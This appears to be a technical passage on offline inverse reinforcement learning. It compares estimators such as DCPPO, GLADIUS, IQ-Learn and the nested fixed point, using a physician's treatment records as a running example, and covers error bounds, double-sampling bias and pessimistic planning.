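The slope of log p is 1/p, so taking the logarithm magnifies errors in small probabilities. If action values range from 0 to H, the least likely action can have a probability of 1/(1 + (|A| − 1)e^H), or about e^(−H)/|A|. Li and colleagues bound each error in log π by e^H times the error in π. Squaring this bound gives a factor of e^(2H), which is about 5 × 10⁸ at H = 10. For the physician, with eight visits and three actions, the full factor H² e^(2H) |A|² is about 5 billion. The bound on her values would therefore be useless for any real clinic's records, although the bound on her policy might be informative.

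(The proof takes e^(−H) as the smallest possible probability, which is slightly too large even with two actions. Using e^(−H)/|A| in the same steps would turn |A|² into |A|⁴.)

The sensitivity is real and not only a product of the proof. With two actions, the log-odds estimated from n choices in one state have a variance of about 1/(n p(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the worse action. The number of choices needed for a standard error of 0.1 grows quickly:

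| Gap in value | Probability of the worse action | Choices needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 510 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 2,200 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 15,000 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 2.2 million |

These numbers grow as e^H, however, not e^(2H). The theorem is looser because it combines the largest possible error in a probability with the largest possible sensitivity, and these do not occur together. When an action is rare, the estimate of its probability has a small absolute error.

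The Hellinger distance can account for this. If two probabilities p and q are both at least m, then |log p − log q| is at most 2|√p − √q|/√m. With m = e^(−H)/|A|, the squared error in a log-probability is at most 4|A|e^H times the squared error in the square root of that probability, which the policy argument already bounds. This replaces e^(2H) with e^H in the bound on squared error. The bound on the unsquared error then has a factor of e^(H/2) instead of e^H, which at H = 10 is about 150 instead of 22,000. Li and colleagues do not use this argument, and they leave open whether the factor can be improved. The table suggests that e^H is about the best possible factor for the squared error when every action's value must be estimated to the same accuracy using only the choices made in that state.

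The exponent is also often smaller than 2H. No action value at visit h can exceed H − h + 1, so the factor at the last visit is e² ≈ 7, not e^(2H). Discounting also lowers the exponent. If γ = 0.9, the largest possible value over eight visits is 5.7 instead of 8, and for a completely short-sighted person (γ = 0) it is 1. An analyst can use these narrower ranges when choosing the function class.

### Attempts to remove the factor

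In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) prove a bound on the reward error with no exponential. They also begin with behavioural cloning, fitting the policy by maximum likelihood with an optional complexity penalty, and assume that every candidate policy gives each action a probability of at least α. Their bound depends on α only through powers of log(1/α), which is about 11 when α = e^(−10)/3.

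Belomestny and colleagues bound a different quantity from the one Li and colleagues ask about, so Li and colleagues' question remains open. Belomestny and colleagues estimate one particular reward from the compatible family, and they weight the error for each action by how often the expert takes it. In the two-action example, the rare action has a squared error of about e^H/n but a weight of about e^(−H), so the exponentials cancel. This weighting suits an analyst who wants to describe the trade-offs behind common choices, but a planner hoping to outperform the physician may need the values of actions she seldom took.

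Research on learning from comparisons has the same difficulty. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) traces it to the flat ends of the logistic curve, where a large change in reward barely changes the probability that a rater prefers one answer. According to *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025), earlier researchers had conjectured that exponential scaling might be unavoidable. The paper's algorithm avoids it by choosing which answers to compare next, which an analyst with a fixed dataset cannot do.

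DCPPO may not need every value to the same accuracy either. Its guarantee for planning assumes that the record covers the optimal policy, so the best action should be reasonably common in the states that policy often reaches. But every value in a state depends on the anchor's log-probability. Taken literally, Li and colleagues' assumption makes the anchor the least likely action in every state, or tied for least likely, so it is statistically about the worst reference point. An anchor that the person takes often would help, provided its reward is known.

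### Choosing the function class and the penalty

A model with too few features will misjudge some groups of patients. Suppose the physician raises the dose for 35 per cent of patients with kidney disease and 70 per cent of the others. A model that omits kidney disease might predict 60 per cent for both groups. Its overall rate would still be right, because logistic regression matches the totals of the features it has. The analyst therefore has to compare predicted and actual choices within groups that the features do not describe, preferably on patients not used to fit the model.

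Neural networks can represent such differences without anyone specifying them, but they need more data. Belomestny and colleagues prove that if Q has roughly b derivatives and the state has k continuous variables, the squared error falls in proportion to the number of observations raised to the power −2b/(2b + k), apart from logarithmic factors. With b = 2 and five variables, halving the squared error takes nearly five times as much data. With 20 variables, it takes 64 times as much. They also prove a lower bound with the same exponent, so without further assumptions a better estimator would not help much.

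An overfitted model is overconfident on held-out choices. For instance, actions it gives a 95 per cent probability might occur only 80 per cent of the time. A penalty on large coefficients corrects this, but too strong a penalty makes the predictions underconfident and shrinks the differences in value. Calibration plots on the probability scale can miss large errors in the log-odds. If the true probability of changing the drug is 0.1 per cent and the model predicts 0.4 per cent, the gap is barely visible on a plot, but the log-odds are wrong by 1.39, which is more than the whole range of a single visit's reward.

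### Actions the person never took

Suppose the physician never changed the drug for any of the 40 patients with the same chart. If each action has its own parameter, the likelihood keeps rising as the value of changing the drug falls, so the estimate of that value diverges to minus infinity. Estimates in a linear model also diverge when some combination of features perfectly predicts the choice.

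A limit on Q or a penalty gives a finite answer, but the data barely affect it. If the person never changes the drug in forty choices, we can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the probability of a change is below about 7 per cent, so its log-odds against all the other actions together are below about −2.6. Relative values of −4 and −8 fit almost equally well. If the estimate sits exactly at the limit, or changes with the penalty while the held-out likelihood stays the same, it comes from the chosen limit or penalty.

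The analyst also has to find out whether the action was available. If the clinic did not stock the other drug, its absence from the record is not evidence of its value, and the analyst should leave it out of the softmax sum for those patients.

### Continuous actions and the scale of the noise

A dose in milligrams can take any value in a range, so the sum in the softmax formula becomes an integral and the policy becomes a probability density. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's results cover this case, whereas Li and colleagues assume a finite set of actions. Dividing the range into a grid makes the set of actions finite, but going from five doses to fifty multiplies the bound on Q by a hundred.

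The grid also changes the inferred values. Suppose the physician raises the dose half the time and keeps it the other half. If "raise" is one action, raising and keeping have equal values. If the analyst splits "raise" into two sizes that the physician uses equally often, each has a probability of 25 per cent and a value 0.69 below keeping, even though the physician's behaviour is the same. An analyst who uses densities has to make this choice explicit by stating a reference measure, which determines how much weight each range of doses receives.

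The analyst also has to assume the scale of the noise, often called the temperature, because choices depend only on the ratio of action values to noise. DCPPO sets it to 1, and Belomestny and colleagues also treat it as known. Suppose two actions at the last visit are worth 1 and 0, but the physician's temperature is 0.25. She will choose the better action 98 per cent of the time, and an analyst who assumes a temperature of 1 will estimate a gap of 4 between the two values. The fitted model will still predict held-out choices accurately, so the error becomes visible only when the recovered reward is 4 on a scale that should stop at 1.

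If the temperature is the same everywhere, the analyst can rescale all the rewards without changing which policy is best, but if it varies, no single rescaling will correct the estimates. For example, a physician who is tired in the evening makes less consistent choices, and the estimated rewards will wrongly imply that she cares less about evening patients.

### When the record is a skewed sample

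Theorem 3.3 averages over the charts in the record, which may not resemble the ones the physician usually sees. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2024) studies records in which the expert's actions are correct but some states appear too often or too rarely. One example is a building where cameras in different rooms record at different rates.

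Seo and colleagues' method, DrilDICE, reweights the record towards states where the cloned policy makes larger errors. It considers only distributions of states that some policy could produce, and penalises those far from the recorded one, because guarding against every possible distribution would put all the weight on the single worst state. They report that DrilDICE outperformed existing offline imitation methods when the distribution of states shifted, including in a simulated four-room building with unbalanced records.

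This kind of reweighting matters in step one mainly when the function class is too simple or the data are scarce. If the class contains the true Q and there is enough data in every relevant state, any weighting leads to the same choice probabilities. If the class is too simple, the weights determine which states have the larger errors. Seo and colleagues want to imitate the expert well in the states the expert visits, whereas DCPPO needs accurate values in the states a better policy would visit. Fitting the model on some clinics and testing it on others might reveal a problem that held-out choices from the same skewed record would not.

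They also assume a deterministic expert, so recording one action too often only means recording the states where the expert takes it too often. If the person follows the softmax model, it also biases the estimated values. Suppose the clinic's software logs every change of treatment but only half of the visits at which the physician kept the dose. The log-odds of every other action against keeping the dose then rise by 0.69. The model would fit the log perfectly, and more data from the same software would not correct the values.

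## Step two: recovering the reward from the Bellman equation

Step one produces an action value for every chart and treatment. Step two recovers the reward by subtracting the discounted expected value of the next chart from that action value. The record contains only one next chart for each decision, so step two has to estimate the expectation, and estimators differ mainly in how they do this from single observations.

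### The regression in DCPPO

Li and colleagues hold the fitted Q̂ and V̂ fixed. For patient i at visit h they compute a target

yᵢ = Q̂ₕ(sᵢ, aᵢ) − γ · V̂ₕ₊₁(sᵢ′)

One target is a noisy estimate of the reward, because that patient may have done unusually well or badly afterwards. The average over many similar patients is much closer. To do the averaging, Li and colleagues assume that the reward is linear in the features, r(s, a) = φ(s, a) · w, and choose the w that minimises

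Σᵢ (φ(sᵢ, aᵢ) · w − yᵢ)² + λ‖w‖²

This is ridge regression, and it has a closed form:

ŵ = (Λ + λI)⁻¹ Σᵢ φ(sᵢ, aᵢ) yᵢ, where Λ = Σᵢ φ(sᵢ, aᵢ) φ(sᵢ, aᵢ)ᵀ

The data matrix Λ records how often each combination of features occurs. Adding λ times the identity matrix I makes Λ invertible even when some combinations never occur, but also shrinks the estimates towards zero. If each pair of chart and treatment has its own feature, the estimated reward for a pair with m recorded visits is its average target multiplied by m/(m + λ). With λ = 1, the estimate is three quarters of the average for three visits and 99 per cent of it for 100 visits.

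Some of this shrinkage is unnecessary. Step one already made Q̂ linear in the same features, with coefficients θ̂, so only the expected value of the next chart needs to be estimated. An analyst could regress V̂(s′) on the features, call the resulting coefficients û, and set ŵ = θ̂ − γû. This gives the same ŵ as the original regression when there is no ridge penalty, and avoids shrinking θ̂ when there is one.

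DCPPO's definition of V as the average of Q under the policy also affects the recovered rewards. If the physician's true state value is the log-sum-exp of Q, DCPPO's V is too low because it omits the policy's entropy. Subtracting this V in the Bellman equation makes the recovered rewards too high, and the error is largest for treatments that lead to charts where she is undecided.

### How accurate the recovered reward is

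Theorem 3.5 of Li and colleagues bounds the error for every chart and treatment at once. Write

‖φ(s, a)‖_Λ = √(φ(s, a)ᵀ (Λ + λI)⁻¹ φ(s, a))

With probability at least 1 − δ, the error |r̂(s, a) − r(s, a)| is at most a constant times

‖φ(s, a)‖_Λ · [√(λd) + (1 + γ) H e^H |A| d √log(nH/(λδ))]

The bracket is the same for every chart and treatment, so only the first factor varies between them. When each chart and treatment has its own feature, Λ is a diagonal matrix of visit counts, and the first factor is 1/√(m + λ) for a pair that appears m times. Suppose that, among patients with one particular chart, the physician raised the dose 30 times, changed the drug three times and never stopped treatment. With λ = 1, the first factor is 0.18 for raising the dose, 0.50 for changing the drug and 1 for stopping treatment.

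Shared features let the analyst learn about one group of patients from another, but only in the combinations that occur in the record. Suppose two features of "raise the dose" describe old age and kidney disease, each equal to 0.7 when present and 0 otherwise, and all 100 patients whose dose was raised had both. For another old patient with kidney disease, the factor is 0.10. For an old patient with healthy kidneys, it is 0.50, because the analyst cannot separate the effect of age from that of kidney disease using this record. A separate feature equal to 0.7 and seen in only two visits would give the same factor.

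The bracket covers three kinds of error. The ridge penalty contributes √(λd), since Li and colleagues assume that ‖w‖ is at most √d. Chance variation in the next charts contributes a term that grows only slowly with n. The largest part comes from step one. If eᵢ is the error that step one passes on to target i, these errors contribute at most √Σeᵢ² in total, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Theorem 3.3 bounds the average squared error by a quantity proportional to 1/n, so the sum over n patients does not grow with n, apart from logarithmic factors. The factor H e^H |A| in the bound on the reward comes from this step-one error.

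For the physician, with eight visits and three actions, that factor is about 72,000. Even with a single feature, and ignoring the other constants, the bound would fall below 1 only after some 5 billion visits with the same chart and treatment. It is useless as a statement of how large the error is. The first factor is still informative about where the error is likely to be larger, and the uncertainty penalty in step three is a multiple of it. (For the anchor action all features are zero, so the factor is also zero. That is right for a reward the analyst really knows, and wrong otherwise.)

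Li and colleagues point out that the bracket would be of order dH if the record included the rewards. Inferring the rewards therefore multiplies the bracket by about e^H |A|. They also prove a version for kernel regression, which has the same structure and the same exponential but replaces the list of features with a measure of similarity between charts.

### Double-sampling bias

DCPPO fixes the values first and then looks for the reward. Other methods adjust Q itself until it satisfies the Bellman equation, and these run into a problem that more data cannot solve. The Bellman error is the gap between an action's value and its reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state. It seems natural to choose Q so that the squared Bellman error is small. With one observed next state per decision, though, the analyst can only compute the square of Q(s, a) − r(s, a) − γV(s′). Kang gives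 its expectation:

E[(Q(s, a) − r(s, a) − γV(s′))²] = (Bellman error)² + γ² · Var(V(s′) | s, a)

Double-sampling bias arises because the variance depends on Q through V. A fitting procedure can therefore reduce the left-hand side by giving the possible next states more similar values, even if this increases the Bellman error.

For example, suppose that keeping the dose at the seventh visit is equally likely to lead to chart C or chart D. At the last visit, the two actions are worth 1 and 0 at chart C, and both are worth 0 at chart D. The log-sum-exp values of the charts are then 1.31 and 0.69. Let γ = 1 and suppose the analyst sets the levels of the values by minimising the equally weighted sum of three squared errors, one for the anchor action at each chart and one for the anchor at the seventh visit. The third error is smallest when Q at the seventh visit equals the average of V(C) and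 V(D), where it is (V(C) − V(D))²/4. Minimising the sum gives V(C) = 1.21 and V(D) = 0.80, so the gap between the charts falls from 0.62 to 0.41.

A second, independent next chart for the same decision would remove the bias, because the expected product of the two differences is the squared Bellman error. Kang's claim that offline data never provide one is true for continuous measurements, but not for charts coarse enough to repeat. In that case, patients with the same chart and treatment provide it, and the analyst can average V over their next charts.

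DCPPO's regression also squares a difference that contains a single next chart, but it does not have the same bias because V̂ is already fixed and only the reward varies during the fit. The variance term is therefore a constant that no choice of reward can reduce. Chance variation makes the estimated reward less precise but does not push it in a particular direction. For example, if V̂(s′) has a standard deviation of 0.5 and γ = 1, 30 visits give a standard error of 0.09. However, step one fitted V̂ to the same next charts, so its errors are not independent of the chance variation. An analyst can avoid this by running step one on half of the patients and step two on the other half.

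### Solving the planning problem for every candidate reward

Rust's original algorithm, the nested fixed point, estimates the reward without any subtraction. The analyst writes the reward as a formula with a few unknown parameters, such as a maintenance cost per mile and the cost of a new engine. An outer loop searches for the parameters that make the recorded choices most likely. For each candidate, an inner loop applies the Bellman equation repeatedly until the values stop changing. The inner loop avoids double-sampling bias by averaging over next states using the transition probabilities, which the analyst has to know or estimate beforehand.

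Each pass through the inner loop reduces the error in the values by a factor of γ. Reducing it a hundredfold takes about 90 passes at γ = 0.95 and about 46,000 at γ = 0.9999, the monthly discount factor in Rust's bus study. With only eight visits, the analyst can work backwards from the last one instead of repeating passes until the values converge. The number of states is a problem either way, because ten measurements with 20 levels each make about 10 trillion charts, and every pass has to go through all of them. Kang describes a variant by Che-Lin Su and Kenneth Judd that treats the values as additional unknowns and the Bellman equation as a constraint. It removes the inner loop but still requires the transition probabilities.

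In return, the method uses the data efficiently when the formula is right, and it assigns rewards to states the demonstrations don't include. A wrong formula makes the rewards wrong everywhere.

### Inverting the choice probabilities

Hotz and Miller start from the choice probabilities, as DCPPO does, and use the anchor's known reward to solve the anchor equation for V, with −log π(a₀ | s) in place of a reward. The analyst can solve this equation by simulation, starting from a chart, repeatedly drawing the next chart from the estimated transition probabilities, and adding up the discounted values of −log π(a₀ | s). The simulated physician has to keep the dose at every visit, because simulating her usual choices would solve a different equation, as Kang notes.

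The method is much faster than the nested fixed point but depends even more on the estimated transition probabilities. Errors in these estimates accumulate over roughly 1/(1 − γ) simulated steps, and the final subtraction uses the estimates again. If the analyst makes no assumption about the form of the probabilities, the amount of data needed for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the number of measurements on the chart. In some problems, the analyst can avoid this difficulty. A new engine puts the bus in the same state whatever its history, so when the analyst compares two plans that both end in a replacement, everything after the replacement cancels. Economists call this property finite dependence, but hardly any medical treatment resets a patient in this way.

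### Learning from observed transitions

The natural next idea is to let the recorded next states stand in for the transition probabilities. Adusumilli and Eckardt (2019), in *Temporal-Difference Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, do this for rewards of the form z(s, a) · θ, where z is a known list of quantities and θ contains the unknown weights. Let h(s, a) be the expected discounted total of z when the person takes a in s and then continues to choose as usual. It satisfies

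h(s, a) = z(s, a) + γ · E[h(s′, a′) | s, a]

where a′ is the person's own next action. A second function, g, collects the expected private shocks in the same way. The person's action value is then h · θ + g, and a logistic regression on the recorded choices estimates θ.

To find h, Adusumilli and Eckardt approximate each of its components as φ(s, a) · ω and require the remaining error to be uncorrelated with every feature. This gives a linear equation for ω:

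Σᵢ φ(sᵢ, aᵢ) [φ(sᵢ, aᵢ) − γ φ(sᵢ′, aᵢ′)]ᵀ ω = Σᵢ φ(sᵢ, aᵢ) z(sᵢ, aᵢ)

The next state's features are not squared, so using a single observed next state causes no double-sampling bias. The system has one equation per feature, regardless of the number of states. With discrete states and suitable features, the result is numerically identical to the standard estimate based on choice probabilities. With continuous states, errors in the estimated choice probabilities carry over to θ, and the paper adds a correction term and sample splitting to limit their effect.

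Their second method, as Kang describes it, is approximate value iteration. The analyst freezes the current estimate of the value function, uses it to compute a target for each recorded transition, fits a new value function to the targets, and repeats. Any regression method works, including neural networks. Freezing the target prevents double-sampling bias within each round, for the same reason as in DCPPO.

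Kang restates both methods in terms of the anchor equation for V and uses a two-state example to show how they can fail. State 1 always leads to state 2, and state 2 leads back to itself. All rewards are zero and γ = 0.99, so the true values are zero. The analyst approximates the value as θ in state 1 and 2θ in state 2, so θ = 0 is exactly right. But 99 per cent of the data come from state 1. If θ starts slightly above zero, state 1 appears undervalued, because the discounted value of its successor is 1.98θ. The update raises θ, which raises the target by nearly twice as much. On average, each update adds 0.97θ times the step size. With a step size of 0.1, θ grows about ten-thousandfold in 100 updates.

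Freezing the target doesn't help in this example, because each round of regression multiplies θ by 1.94. Eight visits require only seven rounds, so the error can't grow forever. But if every round had the same mix of data, an error in the last visit's values would grow about a hundredfold by the first visit.

The updates fail because the data are nearly all from state 1, while the process whose value the analyst is estimating soon reaches state 2 and stays there. Kang proves that the updates converge when the data contain each state as often as the process visits it in the long run. In the anchor version a mismatch is likely, because the equation follows a physician who always keeps the dose, while the data come from one who often changes it. The recursion in the 2019 paper instead follows the person's own next action. Adusumilli and Eckardt prove that their linear equation has exactly one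 solution if γ is below 1 and no feature is redundant. Even in Kang's example, solving the equation directly gives θ = 0, and only the step-by-step updates diverge. The example is a good reason to avoid those updates with an anchor, but a weak objection to the linear estimator that Adusumilli and Eckardt proposed.

### Letting a regulariser choose the reward

IQ-Learn, which Divyansh Garg and colleagues introduced in 2021, works with Q from the start and defines the reward as whatever makes the Bellman equation true:

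r_Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ · E[V(s′) | s, a], with V the log-sum-exp of Q

IQ-Learn then maximises the average of r_Q over the person's decisions, minus (1 − γ) times the average value of the starting state, minus a penalty on large rewards. In the simplest version, the penalty is a multiple of r_Q². Kang shows that the first two terms together equal the average log-likelihood of the recorded actions, so IQ-Learn without the penalty is behavioural cloning. The equality holds because the discounted values of successive states cancel along each trajectory, leaving the average of Q(s, a) − V(s), which is log π(a | s).

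Potential shaping leaves the likelihood unchanged, so only the penalty determines which of the shaped rewards IQ-Learn returns. If a physician at a last visit chooses one action 73 per cent of the time and another 27 per cent, the likelihood fixes the difference between their rewards at 1. A light penalty on squared rewards then gives 0.27 and −0.73, which average to zero under her policy. The values are the same for every chart with those choice probabilities, whether both options are good for the patient or both are bad, because the penalty favours small squared rewards regardless of what the physician wants. An anchor action can also be wrong, but it rests on a claim about the patient that a doctor could dispute.

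The penalty also brings back the earlier difficulty, because r_Q² contains the square of an expectation. Estimating r_Q² from one observed next state adds γ² times the variance of V(s′) to the penalty.

### GLADIUS

Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, combine the likelihood with a Bellman error from which they remove the bias. Their algorithm, GLADIUS, uses the likelihood to fit the differences between action values in each state and the anchor's Bellman equation to fit their level. Since the anchor's reward r₀ is known, the objective contains no unknown reward at all. Each recorded transition contributes

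−log π_Q(a | s) + 1[a = a₀] · {(r₀ + γV(s′) − Q(s, a))² − γ²(V(s′) − ζ(s, a))²}

where π_Q is the softmax policy of Q, V is the log-sum-exp of Q, and 1[a = a₀] equals one for the anchor action and zero otherwise. The new function ζ tries to predict V(s′) from the present state and action. The best prediction is the conditional mean, and its average squared error is the variance that biases the first square. Subtracting it leaves the squared Bellman error. In the example with charts C and D, it removes exactly the quarter of (V(C) − V(D))² that pulled the two values together. Expanding the braces shows why one next state is now enough, because V(s′)² cancels and the remaining terms are linear in V(s′).

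The algorithm alternates between two updates on batches of transitions:

1. Hold Q fixed and take a gradient step on ζ that reduces the average of (V(s′) − ζ(s, a))², using all actions.
2. Hold ζ fixed and take a gradient step on Q that reduces the objective above.

After the last update, the reward is r̂(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γζ(s, a). If every action has only one possible outcome, the variance is zero and the analyst can drop ζ from the fitting. DCPPO ends with the same subtraction but uses its regression in place of ζ. GLADIUS fixes the anchor's reward, whereas DCPPO fixes the anchor's value, so GLADIUS avoids the error that made DCPPO's planner keep the dose unchanged when it should have raised it.

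Kang and colleagues prove that GLADIUS converges to the true Q even though its objective is not convex. The root-mean-square error over the person's own decisions has a statistical part that shrinks as one over the square root of the number of transitions. Its optimisation part shrinks, at best, as one over the fourth root of the number of updates. The proof relies on the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires that

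½‖∇f(x)‖² ≥ c · (f(x) − f*)

for some positive c, where f* is the minimum of f. The slope can then be zero only at a global minimum, so gradient steps cannot get stuck elsewhere.

This requires several assumptions. The function class must contain the true Q, the step sizes must shrink in proportion to one over the number of updates, and a nearly minimal objective must imply a nearly correct Q. The most restrictive assumption is that small changes in the parameters can move the fitted values at all recorded states and actions independently, which requires at least as many parameters as there are such values. Very wide neural networks can satisfy this, but a linear model with a few dozen features fitted to thousands of different charts cannot.

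The same flexibility assumption applies to ζ, where it can defeat the correction. With continuous measurements, each recorded chart and action occurs only once, so a sufficiently flexible ζ can match every observed V(s′) exactly. The subtracted term is then zero and the double-sampling bias returns. Using a smaller network for ζ, or stopping training before it fits the noise, would prevent this in practice, although a smaller network would not meet the conditions of the convergence proof.

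### How the estimators compare in experiments

Kang and colleagues tested GLADIUS on a simulated version of the bus problem. Mileage ranged from 1 to 20. The cost of keeping an engine equaled its mileage, and replacing it cost 5. The discount factor γ was 0.95, and each trajectory covered 100 periods. The nested fixed point method was given the exact transition probabilities and the correct linear form of the costs, while GLADIUS used a small neural network and was given neither. The comparison also included SAmQ, which groups similar states before solving for their values. The table gives the average percentage error of the recovered rewards.

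| Trajectories | GLADIUS | Nested fixed point | SAmQ | IQ-Learn | Cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 4.9 | 114 | 81 |
| 1,000 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 1.6 | 113 | 72 |
| 5,000 | 0.12 | 0.40 | out of memory | 119 | 46 |

IQ-Learn's error does not shrink with more data, as one would expect if the method converges to a different member of the shaped family. Kang and colleagues say the method does not guarantee that the Bellman equation holds. In a later lecture note, Kang gives the better diagnosis that r_Q satisfies the equation by construction but the penalty selects the wrong reward.

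Surprisingly, GLADIUS beat a method that had more correct information. Kang and colleagues attribute this to the uneven data. The error measure weights each mileage by how often it occurs, and in one run with 1,000 trajectories, 71 per cent of the decisions to keep an engine came at mileage 1. GLADIUS estimated the reward for those decisions as −1.000, and the nested fixed point estimated it as −1.012. At mileage 10, which never occurred in that run, the true reward was −10, and the estimates were −9.36 from GLADIUS and −10.12 from the nested fixed point. Uneven data explains the result only partly, because it should not bias a likelihood method that has the right formula. The estimates at mileage 10 matter more for planning, since a policy that improves on the person's may have to visit states the person seldom reached.

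In a harder version, Kang and colleagues added up to 100 irrelevant variables to the state. With 1,000 trajectories, GLADIUS had an error of 1.2 per cent with two extra variables, 6.1 per cent with 20 and 11.4 per cent with 100. SAmQ's error was slightly higher with two variables (1.8 per cent against 1.2) and with five (2.8 against 2.5), and it has no results beyond that. With 100 variables, the network had roughly 1,200 parameters to fit about 160,000 values, so the convergence theorem does not apply and the support for the good result is only empirical. The extra variables were also drawn independently at random in every period and affected neither costs nor mileage, so the network could learn to ignore them. Age and kidney function are much harder to handle because they persist from visit to visit and change what a treatment does.

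The last set of experiments measured imitation rather than reward recovery, on three standard control tasks. Kang and colleagues conclude that cloning consistently did better than GLADIUS, as they had predicted, because it doesn't have to satisfy a Bellman equation. Their results are more mixed. In a simulated moon landing, GLADIUS reached 107 per cent of the expert's score from one demonstration and cloning reached 103 per cent. With seven demonstrations the figures were 101 and 106 per cent, and the standard deviations were 10 points or more. On a pole-balancing task, both matched the expert perfectly. Someone who only wants to reproduce the expert's behaviour under unchanged conditions gains little from using GLADIUS instead of cloning.

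### Choosing an estimator

| Method | What it fits | Transition probabilities | What sets the level of the values |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCPPO | Q by likelihood, then the reward by regression | Not needed | Anchor's value is zero |
| Nested fixed point | Reward parameters by likelihood | Needed | Formula for the reward |
| Hotz–Miller inversion | Choice probabilities, then V | Needed | Anchor's reward |
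| Adusumilli and Eckardt's linear method | Discounted totals, then reward weights | Not needed | Formula for the reward |
| IQ-Learn | Q by likelihood plus a penalty | Not needed | Preference for small rewards |
| GLADIUS | Q by likelihood plus the anchor's Bellman error | Not needed | Anchor's reward |

The choice of estimator should start with the last column, because an error there does not shrink with more data. An economist who can defend a formula for costs should use it. The nested fixed point is then a strong choice if there are few states and the transition probabilities are known. If the states are numerous or continuous, the same economist can use Adusumilli and Eckardt's linear method. If there is no credible formula but one action has a known reward, GLADIUS or the inversion can use that action as an anchor. Both require the person to have taken the anchor action often enough,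 in enough different states, to show what follows it. The physician's record provides neither a formula nor a good anchor, and switching estimators would not supply one.

The pessimistic planner that uses the recovered reward also needs an estimate of the reward's uncertainty for each action, including the rare ones. The guarantee for GLADIUS averages the error over the person's own decisions, so a large error on a treatment she almost never chose barely affects it. DCPPO's regression provides a separate uncertainty factor for every chart and treatment. This is a strong reason to prefer it for planning, despite the very large constant in its bound.

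The two approaches can also be combined. With eight visits and an anchor treatment whose reward is known, the analyst can first fit the log-odds by likelihood. The analyst then works backwards from the last visit to set the level of V, regressing the next chart's value on the present chart among patients who received the anchor. These values replace DCPPO's in its ridge regression, which gives each reward and its factor ‖φ(s, a)‖_Λ. The factor does not include the error from setting the levels, so the analyst has to add an allowance for it, especially for charts where the physician rarely chose the anchor.

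## Step three: planning with a penalty for uncertainty

Step two produces an estimated reward for every chart and treatment, and some of these estimates are based on only three patients. Greedy planning, which works backwards from the last visit and chooses the treatment with the highest estimated total each time, fails because the highest of several estimates is usually too high.

### Why the highest estimate misleads

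Jin and colleagues illustrate the problem with a single decision. Each recorded outcome is the action's true value plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, and an action's estimated value is the average of its recorded outcomes. Suppose the standard treatment has a true value of 0.80 and enough records that its estimate is right. An unusual treatment has a true value of 0.50 and only three records, so its estimate has a standard error of 0.58 and exceeds 0.80 about 30 per cent of the time. With ten such treatments, at least one estimate exceeds 0.80 about 97 per cent of the time, and the greedy planner then picks a treatment that is worse by 0.30.

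Each of the eleven estimates is unbiased. The error arises because the planner uses the same data to estimate the values and to choose between them, and in the offline setting no new trial will expose it. The error grows when there are several visits, because an overestimate at the last visit raises the apparent value of every treatment that leads there, and the planner then chooses the highest estimate again.

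Pessimism subtracts an uncertainty penalty Γ from each estimate before comparing them. When each chart and treatment has its own feature, the usual penalty for a pair with m records is β/√(m + λ). With β = 1 and λ = 1, two actions might compare like this:

| Records | Estimate | Penalty | Penalised value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The order reverses, as it would for any β above 0.5. But β = 1 is too small for the case with ten unusual treatments, where the planner would still pick one of them 70 per cent of the time. This falls to 25 per cent at β = 2 and 5 per cent at β = 3. The penalty has to cover the largest of many errors, so β has to grow with the number of comparisons, though only slowly.

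### Pessimistic value iteration

The planner in DCPPO is the pessimistic value iteration of Jin and colleagues, with the recovered reward in place of an observed one. A tilde now marks the planner's values, to distinguish them from the physician's V̂ and Q̂. The planner sets Ṽ to zero after the last visit. Then, for each visit h from the last to the first, it does the following:

1. Regress the next value. Compute Ṽₕ₊₁(sᵢ′) for each recorded next chart and fit it to the features of the present chart and treatment by ridge regression. The coefficients are ũ = (Λ + λI)⁻¹ Σᵢ φ(sᵢ, aᵢ) Ṽₕ₊₁(sᵢ′), and φ(s, a) · ũ estimates the expected value of the next chart.
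2. Add the recovered reward r̂(s, a).
3. Subtract the penalty Γ(s, a) = β‖φ(s, a)‖_Λ.
4. Clip the result to lie between 0 and H − h + 1, the least and the most that the remaining visits can yield. This gives Q̃(s, a).
5. Take the action with the highest Q̃(s, a) as the policy for s, and its value as Ṽ(s).

Each visit needs one linear regression and no simulation. The regression uses the same data matrix Λ as step two, so the analyst inverts it only once per visit.

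### Why the loss is at most twice the penalty

A penalty is valid if, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|r̂(s, a) + φ(s, a) · ũ − r(s, a) − E[Ṽ(s′) | s, a]| ≤ Γ(s, a)

for every chart, treatment and visit at once. This condition limits the error of a single backward step. It does not require Ṽ to be close to the optimal value, only that the planner can estimate the average of its own Ṽ over the next charts.

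If the inequality holds, subtracting the penalty cancels any overestimate, so Q̃(s, a) is never above r(s, a) + E[Ṽ(s′) | s, a]. Raising a negative result to zero preserves this bound, since rewards and values are never negative. By induction backwards from the last visit, Ṽ(s) is at most the true total reward from following the learned policy from s.

Q̃(s, a) also falls short of r(s, a) + E[Ṽ(s′) | s, a] by at most 2Γ(s, a), with one Γ for a possible underestimate and one for the subtraction. Let a* be the optimal action in s and V* the optimal value. The planner chose the action with the highest Q̃, so Ṽ(s) is at least Q̃(s, a*), and

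V*(s) − Ṽ(s) ≤ 2Γ(s, a*) + E[V*(s′) − Ṽ(s′) | s, a*]

The last term is the same gap one visit later. Applying the inequality again at each later visit gives

V*(s₁) − Ṽ(s₁) ≤ 2 Σₕ E*[Γₕ(sₕ, aₕ)]

where E* averages over the charts and treatments that occur under the optimal policy. Since the learned policy really achieves at least Ṽ(s₁), its suboptimality is no larger than the right-hand side.

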